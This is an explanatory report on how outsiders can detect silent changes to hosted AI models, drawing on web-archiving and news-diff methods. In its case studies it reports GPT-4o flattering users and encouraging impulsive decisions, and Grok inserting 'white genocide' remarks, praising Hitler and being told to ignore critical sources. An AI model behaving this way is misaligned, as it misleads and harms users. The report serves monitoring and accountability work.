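# Detecting unannounced changes in the answers of hosted AI models

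## What lies behind a hosted model's name

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a company's servers. People use it through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API (an interface that lets other programs send it questions), and they never have a copy. The company can therefore change the model, or the software around it, and keep offering it under the same name. Someone who asks in March and again in April how many people died in a war may get different answers, with no notice of any change and no way to return to the old version.

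Outsiders who want to detect such changes face two difficulties. A hosted model's answers vary even when nobody has changed anything, so a difference between two answers is weak evidence of a change. The model's name also covers other parts of the system that produces the answers, so a company can truthfully say that "the model" is the same when a change elsewhere in the system has altered them.

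### How a hosted system produces an answer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Software uses these weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. New weights shift all of these probabilities, so a company that retrains a model to be friendlier may also change its answers about tax policy.

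The user's question is only part of the text that the model processes. The provider puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions on matters such as tone, length and sources. A chat product may also add earlier turns of the conversation, stored notes about the user, and web pages fetched by a search tool. With search switched on, the answer to a factual question depends partly on which pages the search engine ranks highly at the time. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek named web search, file input, the reading of linked pages, voice and safety checks as the features that work alongside the model in its app, according to its *Change Log* (2026) for developers. It offered them to developers as options in the API, so a developer who leaves them off is testing a system with fewer features than the one app users get.

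Some parts leave no trace in the text. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers, can replace a reply with a refusal. A router decides which model or group of servers handles a request. A reasoning effort setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. A company can also reduce the model's numerical precision by storing each weight in fewer bits, known as quantization, which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its output.

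These parts differ between companies as well as over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares hosts that serve the same models. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while the hosting company Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, but OpenAI's own API has no such filter. The unit to test is therefore the endpoint, meaning one address at one company through which programs send questions to a named model.

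### Aliases, pinned versions and silent changes

An alias is a stable model name that the provider can point at a newer model. Anthropic states in its documentation that its Claude aliases "update over time", and Google describes its Gemini aliases similarly. A pinned version, which providers often call a snapshot, is a name meant to refer permanently to one fixed model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. A date in the name suggests that a version is pinned, but not every pinned version has one. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic has given fixed models names without dates since its Claude 4.6 generation.

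At best, pinning fixes the weights, and the provider can still change a classifier or the servers. The model name in an API response is the provider's own assertion, and Abraham and Bucknall found no company whose customers could check it against the system used in the company's published safety tests.

A silent change is a change that affects a system's answers and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. The definition comes from Abraham and Bucknall, who call it a silent update and who also score companies on how well they disclose such things. They sort changes by where in the system they occur:

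- At the *model layer* the provider alters the weights, by further training, by quantization, or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).
- At the *system layer* it alters what surrounds the weights: the system prompt, classifiers, search, tools, routing, the computing time allowed for reasoning, or the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens.
- The *surface layer* covers differences between products that carry the same model's name, such as a chatbot and an API, and the swapping of one model for another in the middle of a conversation.

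The definition covers both accidental and deliberate changes. It includes an unannounced adjustment to a safety filter, even if the model's weights stay the same. It excludes a completely new model released under an old name if the provider announces it properly.

### Why an unchanged system gives varying answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The software that picks the next token draws at random from the probabilities, because always taking the likeliest token tends to give flat and repetitive prose. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the raw score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

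p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take just two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the leader has a 73% chance, at 0.5 it has 88%, and at 0.1 more than 99.99%. At zero the formula breaks down, and the software simply takes the top score every time. Many providers also cut off the unlikely tail: Anthropic samples only from the likeliest tokens that together reach a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9% of the probability.

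Setting the temperature to zero often fails to make answers repeatable, because computers round numbers. Anthropic calculates next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right in bf16, rounding at each step, gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Hardware usually keeps more digits during a sum, so the discrepancies in practice are smaller, but they arise in the same way. The order of the additions can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Each token becomes part of the text used to predict the next, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

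Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report of September 2025, describes an extreme case. In December 2024 the company discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because two steps of the calculation ran at different precision and could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic patched the bug, but the milder effects of ordinary rounding will remain.

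This variation between answers from an unchanged system is called sampling noise. Drift is a change over time, sudden or gradual, in the distribution of answers that goes beyond the noise. If a model calls some policy a failure in 70 runs out of 100, a count of 66 next month would be consistent with noise, but a count of 20 would be strong evidence of drift. Abraham and Bucknall caution that temperature zero or a fixed seed (a number that fixes the random draws) can reduce the variation within one snapshot, but neither guarantees that the same snapshot will be in use next month.

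Sampling noise is also why user complaints do not establish that a system has changed. People also complain about unchanged systems, and Anthropic has admitted that it could not at first tell justified complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A provider's own statement is much stronger evidence, even though it comes from an interested party. Providers have made such statements about changes at all three layers.

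### Ten releases of deepseek-chat

For a long time, deepseek-chat was the standard model name in DeepSeek's API. According to DeepSeek's log, the name referred to ten successive releases in nineteen months.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better instruction following (63.9% to 77.6% on one benchmark) |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning (55.0% to 71.0% on a mathematics test) |
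| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Gains in mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, same way of calling it |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning; writing style closer to the R1 reasoning model |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | The name now means the "non-thinking" mode of a combined model |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
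| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No description in the log |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | No description in the log |

The intervals between the ten changes run from seven days to five months, so a quarterly test of deepseek-chat would have missed some of these models. None of the changes was strictly silent, since DeepSeek's log gave each a version name and a date. But a developer who never read the log might not have noticed them, because the program kept running with the same model name. The log is also of little help with the substance of answers. Its scores concern mathematics, coding, instruction following and the like, and none of the ten entries covers how the model treats a political dispute.

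In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the old name at V4-Flash and scheduled the name to be retired on 24 July. The successor name, deepseek-v4-flash, looks like a pinned version, but it referred to at least three models within five months. On 31 July DeepSeek switched it to a retrained model of the same size and design in the API, but not in the app or on the website. On 10 September it retired that model and routed the name to V4.1 Flash.

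### New weights for GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the clearest confirmed case of a change at the model layer. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already given it five major updates under the same name since its launch in May 2024, each involving new training. The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

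OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an amended system prompt, and the old weights again, so a tester who saved one answer a day would have recorded answers from several different systems.

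Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of ChatGPT users seemed to like the new version in a trial. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported the problem after the launch, before OpenAI rolled the model back. OpenAI confirmed the problem on 29 April, five days after the rollout began, in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback.

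OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May. The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also conceded that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

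OpenAI's admission that it misjudged the size of its own change matters more here than its technical admission, because the company had relied on that judgement when deciding what to tell the public.

### Grok's instructions

A company can change a system prompt within minutes, without retraining the model. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, such changes have directly affected political answers. The company's chatbot, Grok, also has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users' posts.

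In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, blamed a colleague who had recently arrived from OpenAI, and said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). Users could easily detect the change without comparing Grok's answers because xAI let them view the prompt.

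X users and journalists noticed the change of 14 May 2025 from Grok's answers instead. Grok had begun inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, including one about a baseball player's salary, and people shared screenshots. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the behaviour stopped within a few hours, many of the replies were deleted, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, the company confirmed that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

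xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and xAI now keeps the prompts for its chat assistant and for the X account in a public repository called grok-prompts. It did not give the wording of the modification, the person responsible or the way past its review process, as VentureBeat pointed out. Grok itself, when users asked, blamed a "rogue employee". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is one more generated answer, though, and it adds nothing to the evidence.

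Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to code upstream of the X account brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI says it observed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but they were public, and it is unclear whether staff or users noticed them first. On 9 July Musk attributed the trouble to a bot that was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave its full explanation late on 11 July, four days after the change. It had tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to three of them. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like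 a human and be engaging.

xAI published the new system prompt on GitHub. But when the programmer Simon Willison searched the history of the prompts xAI had published until then, he did not find the "politically correct" line. xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May so that the public could review every change, but it was updating the repository by hand, and the next important change did not appear there. A published prompt is good evidence of what a company says it is running, but the model's answers are still needed to check it.

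### Faults in the servers that run Claude

Anthropic's postmortem concerns a period in which the company had no intention of changing its models' answers at all. Three separate faults overlapped in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in load balancing on 29 August the share rose, to 16% in the worst hour.
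- From 25 August a misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that had no business in the answer, so that Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in a reply to an English question.
- Also in late August, Anthropic rewrote its token-selection code and removed the workaround of December 2024. That exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on batch size and configuration.

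Users noticed the problem first, in early August. Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, as complaints kept growing. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, and the postmortem appeared on 17 September. Anthropic therefore confirmed the routing error more than five weeks after it began. The company gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests did not capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the problem look random.

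An outsider would also have struggled to detect the fault. With 0.8% of requests affected, someone who sent 100 independent questions would have had a 45% chance of missing it. Actual requests were not quite independent because routing was "sticky". Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected far more that month than the average suggests. Anthropic fixed the fault by replacing the approximate method with an exact one, and warned that this change, too, might slightly alter which tokens are included.

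Misrouting belongs to the system layer in Abraham and Bucknall's list, but a compiler bug in the token-selection code appears nowhere on it. The bug changed the answers without any version name to mark the change, and without a date until the postmortem. Pinning a version would not have protected against it.

### Differences between products in 2026

A comparable case in spring 2026 involved changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a line to the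 system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One later test showed that the prompt change reduced performance by 3%.

Users again noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems. It published its findings on 23 April, seven weeks after the earliest change, and had by then reversed or fixed all three, the last on 20 April. A message in the product had explained the lower effort setting at the time, but Anthropic did not know it had introduced the caching bug. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected throughout. Someone monitoring Claude Opus 4.6 through the API would have recorded a stable model during the weeks when Claude Code users were complaining, with good reason, about the same model.

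A company can also deliberately and publicly offer different versions of a model under the same name in different products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company gave ChatGPT new versions of its models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026. Its programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier versions under the same two names. OpenAI called them the July and August models in its safety documentation to tell them apart.

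## How newsrooms and web archives track pages that change without notice

Web pages have long posed the same problem as hosted models. The owner can rewrite a page at any time without changing its address, and a reader who remembers different wording rarely has a copy. The New York Times once opened a report on Occupy Wall Street by stating that police had arrested demonstrators after allowing them onto a bridge, then rewrote the opening to remove the part about allowing them on. Price and Sullivan (2013), a programmer and the newspaper's public editor, attributed the discovery to luck in their talk *NewsDiffs*, saying that someone must have kept the old version open in a browser tab.

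Web archives and news-tracking projects check pages routinely instead of relying on luck. Their methods need adapting to work on AI answers, but they apply almost directly to the documents AI companies publish about their models.

### How an archive stores and retrieves a page

A web archive relies on a crawler, a program that requests a page from its address much as a browser does and then follows the links it finds there. The archive writes the whole exchange into a WARC file (short for Web ARChive), a container format that became an international standard in 2009. According to the Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format*, every record in such a file starts with a header that must give its date, type and length. There are eight types of record, and Blumenthal (2021), in *The stack*, an introduction for users of the Internet Archive's Archive-It service, explains what each is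 for. Four of them do most of the work:

- A *warcinfo* record names the software that made the file, the machine it ran on and the time.
- A *request* record holds the exact request that the crawler sent.
- A *response* record holds the server's full reply, including the page's code or image.
- A *revisit* record covers a page that has not changed since an earlier visit. The software calculates a checksum, a short code derived from the content, and if it matches the old one the archive stores a pointer to the earlier copy.

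The revisit record saves disk space. It also shows that the page still had its old text on a particular day, which narrows down when a later edit took place.

To find the right copy again, software can use a protocol called Memento, which Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013), in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*, specified. A memento is a stored past state of a page. A TimeGate is a service that finds the memento for a given date, and a TimeMap lists all the mementos that a server knows of. In a typical case the exchange runs as follows:

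1. The reader's software requests the page at its ordinary address and adds the date it wants, say 31 May 2007 at 20:35.
2. The live site replies with a link to a TimeGate.
3. The software sends the same date to the TimeGate.
4. The TimeGate chooses a memento and redirects the software to it, adding a link to the TimeMap.
5. The software fetches the memento, whose header gives the date of that particular copy, perhaps 30 May at 18:47.

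By including the date in that last header, the archive commits to keeping the stored content unchanged. The server chooses the memento by its own rule, for example the nearest in time, so the copy may come from before or after the time the reader requested. Anyone citing it should give the date of the copy. An archive also needs permission to fetch pages, and several major publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, according to *AI scraping is unintentionally hurting the Wayback Machine* (2026).

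### From two captures to a diff

Tracking projects save dated copies of the same pages, called captures, on a schedule. They strip away everything except the text they care about, then run a program that compares two captures by lining up the passages they share. The resulting comparison, called a diff, marks unmatched text in the older capture as deleted and unmatched text in the newer one as inserted. A person then decides whether the edit matters.

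Which parts of a page to ignore depends on the question. In *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021) ignored navigation menus and footers when they counted how often pages used the term "climate change", because a menu repeats the same words on every page. They included menus when they studied how easily people could reach a page, because a link in the main menu makes a page much easier to find.

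The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *The Times They Are A-Changin'*, by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, gives the example of a news report about Russian officials moving some 60,000 people out of Kherson. A one-word edit changed the reported destination from the western side of the Dnipro to the eastern side, reversing a key point of the paragraph. Conversely, an editor can reorder half an article without changing its meaning.

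### Edits to news articles

The journalist Jennifer 8. Lee and the programmers Eric and Greg Price created NewsDiffs at a hackathon at MIT in June 2012, building the first version in a weekend. A scraper collected articles from the New York Times, CNN, Politico and the BBC, and a parser reduced each one to plain text. The project stored the text in git, version-control software that keeps every past state of a file, and a public website showed the differences between versions. Each site needed its own parser, so adding a site took 30 to 40 lines of code and perhaps an hour.

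By March 2013 NewsDiffs was tracking 28,000 Times articles. Price and Sullivan reported that 44% of them had changed at least once and 15% at least three times, while only 9% carried an official correction. Many of the unmarked changes must have been ordinary reporting, with reporters adding to hurried stories over the day. Consistent with this, the share of articles that changed was higher in the sports, New York and world sections (55–60%) than in opinion, books and fashion (20–30%).

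Some unannounced edits were more substantial. After the former New York mayor Ed Koch died in February 2013, the Times added paragraphs to its obituary about his failure to address the AIDS crisis. It also replaced the phrase "closeted homosexual" with "gay man". CJR's *Tracking the NYT's evolving Koch obit* (2013) pointed out that the newspaper's policy was to avoid the word "homosexual", so comparing the versions revealed that the Times had breached its own standards and fixed the wording without a correction.

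Eric Price told CJR that NewsDiffs captured so many changes every day that nobody was searching the site for interesting ones. The project aimed to keep a reference for changes already known to be interesting, find new ones, and support research on how journalists edit. Price and Sullivan conceded that it did only the first of these well.

Tsoukaladelis and colleagues used AI models to help sort the backlog. They collected 608,723 articles from American and British publishers over nine months and found that 166,712 (27%) had changed after publication. Fewer than 5% of the changed articles had an editor's note or other explicit correction. About 40% acknowledged an update in some way, mostly with an "Updated" label that didn't say what was different. The researchers then gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, 500 pairs of old and new paragraphs from each publisher and asked whether the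 new version followed from the old. The answer was no in about 22% of cases. They also checked 50 pairs per publisher by hand and estimated GPT-3's accuracy at 90% on average, which is good enough for choosing what a person should read next but too low to support an accusation against a particular editor.

The crawler captured each article once on publication and once at the end of the study, so it missed edits that were reversed before the second capture. That may be one reason why the share of changed articles was lower than in the NewsDiffs data, although the two projects also covered different publishers in different years.

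When a tracker publishes an embarrassing diff, its operator may also have to show that the earlier text is real. MITH, a digital humanities centre at the University of Maryland, has described a tool called diffengine that posts edits to news stories on social media, with links to the before and after copies in a public web archive. Readers can then check the edit without trusting the operator.

### US government pages since 2016

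The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) is a North American network of researchers and volunteers that has followed changes to US federal websites since 2016. It differs from NewsDiffs mainly in how much of the reading people do.

EDGI's early work shows that archiving must begin before the changes it is meant to detect, because missing captures can't be recovered later. By 2018 EDGI had a list of some 40,000 addresses. Nost and colleagues wanted to measure how federal pages had changed between the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2020, so they needed a capture of each page from both periods. Only 9,144 of the 40,378 addresses met that condition and a few minor ones, largely because intensive archiving of these sites had begun only after the November 2016 election. Across the pages that remained, the use of "climate change" had fallen by an estimated 38%.

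The system was already in place when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked over the next six months. EDGI or the Internet Archive captured each of 4,429 pages every other weekday and saved it as a WARC file. EDGI's software compared the versions and flagged potentially significant differences, which team members then read. They discarded corrected typos, invisible code changes and routine news updates, and catalogued the rest in a public tracker, with a description of each change and links to the raw page before and after.

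The team recorded 879 important changes on 639 pages. It counted 632 in the first 100 days, compared with 371 in the same period of 2017, even though it was watching more than 25,000 pages then, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). That is strong evidence of an increase, but EDGI chose the 2025 pages partly by looking at what the first Trump administration had altered, so these pages were more likely to be changed. The pace later dropped, from an average of 42 changes a week in the first 100 days to 22 afterwards. EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the full-year total at over 900, on more than 5,000 pages, which suggests that after July either the agencies edited much less or the volunteers catalogued much less.

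Human readers correctly interpreted changes to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pages that a keyword count would have missed or overstated. The agency deleted seven entries from a page of definitions, including "climate justice" and "disadvantaged community". It kept the entry for "vulnerable community" but rewrote the definition so that it no longer mentioned factors such as income or race. A keyword count would have detected the deletions but missed the rewrite. On other pages, the EPA changed the heading "Environmental Justice and Equity" to "Population Impacts" but left the paragraphs underneath, on how vulnerability differs between communities, unchanged. A keyword count would have wrongly indicated that this information had been removed.

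EDGI's numbers cover its own list of pages, 62% of them from the EPA, not the whole federal web. The team could also miss edits that an agency reversed between two captures or that the software failed to flag.

It is also impossible to tell from a diff alone why someone made an edit. In 2017 the National Park Service took down the climate action plans of 92 national parks, which alarmed scientists and campaigners. It eventually restored the plans after updating them to meet accessibility requirements. Nost and colleagues also found that agency staff sometimes censored themselves without orders from political appointees. For instance, the EPA renamed its Climate Ready Water Utilities programme Creating Resilient Water Utilities right after the 2016 election, while Barack Obama was still president.

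### What carries over to AI answers

The missing captures of 2016 are the best argument for saving AI answers before anyone suspects a change. The argument is stronger for answers than for pages, because the Wayback Machine happened to have stored thousands of the pages that EDGI later needed, while an old answer to a particular question is available only if someone asked that question at the time and kept the reply.

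The other practices need only small changes to work for model answers. An archive of answers can keep a public version history, as NewsDiffs did, and deposit copies with a third party, as diffengine does. It can also store the full request next to each response, as a WARC file does, including the exact question, the endpoint, the settings and any earlier turns of the conversation. The archive can write down in advance which edits matter. EDGI's *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page* lists an edit as important if it substantively changes the content, if it alters the focus, tone or emphasis, or if it adds, removes or redirects certain links. Similar rules for answers would include a new death toll or a dropped attribution ("according to the health ministry") but exclude a friendlier greeting. If the archive publishes the raw captures alongside its verdicts, as EDGI does, people who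 disagree with its selection can make their own.

Hosted models need a different method of comparison from web pages. EDGI can define a change as any difference between the code of two successive versions because a page normally stays the same until somebody edits it. The Archive's checksums depend on the same fact. With a hosted model, sampling noise alone would change the checksum and fill a diff with insertions and deletions, so a monitor has to compare batches of answers.

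A chat product's answer can also depend on who is asking, whereas a web page looks much the same to everyone who opens it at a given moment, so one tester's capture shows only what that tester received. Crawlers find new pages by following links, but chatbot answers don't link to one another, so an archive can record answers only to the questions someone chose to ask. This is also true of the Internet Archive's own collection of chatbot answers.

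A person usually chose the new words on an edited page, but a model's answer on abortion or Taiwan may change as a side effect of retraining for some other purpose. Guessing at the motive behind a changed answer is therefore riskier than it was with the Park Service's missing plans.

### Diffs of the documents around a model

AI companies publish system prompts, changelogs, usage policies, safety frameworks and specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents have fixed addresses and do not vary between requests, so ordinary web tracking works on them. Open Terms Archive has fetched 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It uses a server in Bremen and tracks the terms for the European Union, which may differ from those for American users.

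A diff shows that a document changed, but not whether the change was announced. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) describes a way to check, using policies of YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok from the last five months of 2025. After finding an edit in the diffs, the researchers searched press releases, news reports, in-app notices, emails and user forums for an announcement. They found, for example, that YouTube had removed colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances on 9 October with no notice beyond the new text itself. The study collected examples and did not estimate how often platforms change policies without announcing it. Its classifications also need checking, because it lists a YouTube privacy change as having at least 30 days' notice, although the dates it gives, 29 July and 13 August, are 15 days apart.

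Archived copies can show what a page used to say even if nobody was tracking it at the time. For their scorecard of what AI companies disclose, Abraham and Bucknall used the Internet Archive to reconstruct providers' documentation as it stood twelve, six, three and one months earlier. They supported each score with a URL, an access date and a word-for-word quotation. Four snapshots in a year can miss short-lived wording, just as two captures of a news article can.

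System prompts are the documents most closely tied to a model's answers, and Anthropic's published prompts go back to Claude 3 in July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which overlooks xAI's repository. Willison had Claude Code download the prompt page as plain text, split it into a separate file for each model, and commit the versions to git in order, using Anthropic's publication dates. A single command then shows every line that differs between the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April.

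This history is limited as evidence in two ways. First, the dates come from Anthropic. If the company quietly corrected an old entry, the corrected text would appear in the reconstruction under the original date, and only an independent capture from the time could reveal the correction. Second, the comparison spans two models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and its new prompt together, so if Claude began to answer a political question differently on 16 April, the diff could not show how much of the change came from the prompt and how much from the new weights. Comparing two dated prompts for the same model is more useful for detecting silent changes, and Anthropic's page lists several entries for some models.

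The introduction to that page has changed too, and two of its wordings make a small diff that fits in a table.

| Subject | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Web interface and mobile apps | Web interface, desktop apps and mobile apps |
| Information the prompt supplies | The current date, for example | Anthropic's current models and products, for example |
| Behaviour the prompt encourages | "always providing code snippets in Markdown" | "discussing topics factually and objectively" |
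| Versions not published | No mention | Other versions exist, and the pages do not publish them |
| API | Prompt updates do not apply | Prompt updates do not apply |

The third row may not show a shift from formatting to political neutrality, because each wording gives only one example of what the prompt encourages, and a prompt can contain both instructions throughout. The fourth row matters more. In *System prompts*, Anthropic states that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions. Someone who diffs the published prompts to explain a changed answer about a recent war, for which a user would probably want search, may be reading instructions that the model never received. The text alone doesn't show which wording is older, or whether Anthropic started using unpublished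 versions or only started mentioning them. Dated captures of both wordings would establish their order.

Even a complete prompt history would reveal little about a model's behaviour. A model may ignore a new instruction, or a single line may affect answers on subjects it never mentions, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Behaviour can also change without any edit to a published page, as it did when GPT-4o was retrained and when Anthropic's token-selection code had a fault. Companies can likewise violate a policy without editing it. Watchtower, a dashboard run by the watchdog group The Midas Project, tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI evaded its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If so, comparing versions of the framework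 would not have revealed it, because the text had not changed.

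## Choosing questions that can be asked again for years

A monitoring programme starts with a set of probe questions, because an archive of answers covers only the questions testers ask. Testers repeat these questions in the same words to detect drift. The questions have to stay meaningful for years, and the test design has to help testers tell one cause of a changed answer from another.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, name four difficulties, and each requires something of the design:

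- Answers are *dynamic*, varying both by chance and with changes to the system or the web. Testers need several answers to each question per round, and rounds close enough together to date a change.
- Answers are *ephemeral*, so the programme has to save them from the start and include subjects that are not yet controversial.
- Models are *embedded* in larger products, and a phone may run a smaller model than the cloud does. Testers should treat each product and endpoint as a separate series.
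- Answers are *personalized*. ChatGPT gained a memory of its users in 2024, and most rivals followed. Testers need accounts without a history.

Answers from a blank account can be compared over time, but they are the answers a new user gets, and a regular user may see different ones.

### Fixed, event-driven and baseline questions

The most useful scheme for sorting probe questions comes from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). They queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using 573 handwritten election questions and 32 from benchmarks. Two of their question types, "endogenous" and "exogenous", are more plainly called "fixed" and "event-driven".

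| Type | Number | Example | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 158 | When the 2024 presidential election takes place | Only a change in the system |
| Event-driven | 415 | Which candidate voters trust most on healthcare | A change in the system or in the world |
| Baseline | 32 | A school mathematics problem | Only a change in the system, and not one specific to elections |

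Suppose a tester had been asking a model three questions in July 2024: what Americans were debating about healthcare before 2024, which candidate voters trusted most on healthcare, and how to solve a sum. Joe Biden left the race on 21 July, so a model with web search should then have changed its answer to the second question. If its first answer also changed that week, Biden's withdrawal would be a poor explanation, and the tester should suspect a change to the system. A change in all three answers would suggest a broad cause, such as new weights. If only the two political answers changed, a new election safeguard would be a better guess, although retraining can also change a model's political answers without affecting its arithmetic.

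Questions whose correct answers stay the same are harder to write than they seem. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), which sorts questions by whether their answers last, mostly treats facts as established if they have stood for 20 to 30 years. "Who is the president?" fails this test, as does a question about the largest known star, because astronomers recently found a larger one. Political questions as people normally phrase them rarely pass, but adding a cut-off date helps. Cen and colleagues asked about candidates' voting records in the years before 2024, which later votes cannot alter. Historians may still revise the death toll of an old war, so testers should keep a dated answer key with sources and record when the correct answer changes.

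Event-driven questions can lose their subjects. Cen and colleagues added Kamala Harris to their questions two days after Biden withdrew, but kept asking about Biden so that no series of answers ended early. Asking about "the Democratic candidate" would have avoided the extra questions, but an answer could then change because the model interpreted the phrase as referring to a different person.

The baseline questions have known answers and came from public tests of mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. A programme starting now should choose harder ones, because if a model already gets every question right, the baseline can reveal a decline but not an improvement.

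### Controls for locating a cause

Turning web search off is the most informative control. Without search, a model with unchanged weights receives no information about new events, so even its answers to questions about current events should stay the same, apart from sampling noise. One exception is when the provider inserts the current date into the system prompt, which may be enough to make the model describe an "upcoming" election as past.

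Cen and colleagues ran three models with and without a search tool. They also sent their questions directly to Google every day and saved the results. If an answer changes only with search on, these records can show whether the search results changed at the same time. Their search tool was a third-party add-on because the models had no built-in search at the time. Testers can now use the provider's own search, which is closer to what users get, but they should save the pages it cites.

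Another control is to put the same questions to the API and the chat product. In spring 2026 this would have shown that the faults affected Claude Code but not the API. Cen and colleagues left out chat products because of limits on the number of questions and because earlier chats could influence later ones. Avoiding that influence would have meant opening new accounts every day. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested chat products on a smaller scale, running two long prompts twice a day for 30 days on five chatbot configurations, with a fresh temporary chat for each of the 600 runs.

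Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Even a wrong answer can be useful, because a sudden change in it suggests that something behind the interface has changed. If a chatbot refused to give scores, Vasilyev repeated the run in a new chat. This rule is less suitable for monitoring. Testers should keep refusals in their results, since a rise in refusals may itself be a sign of drift.

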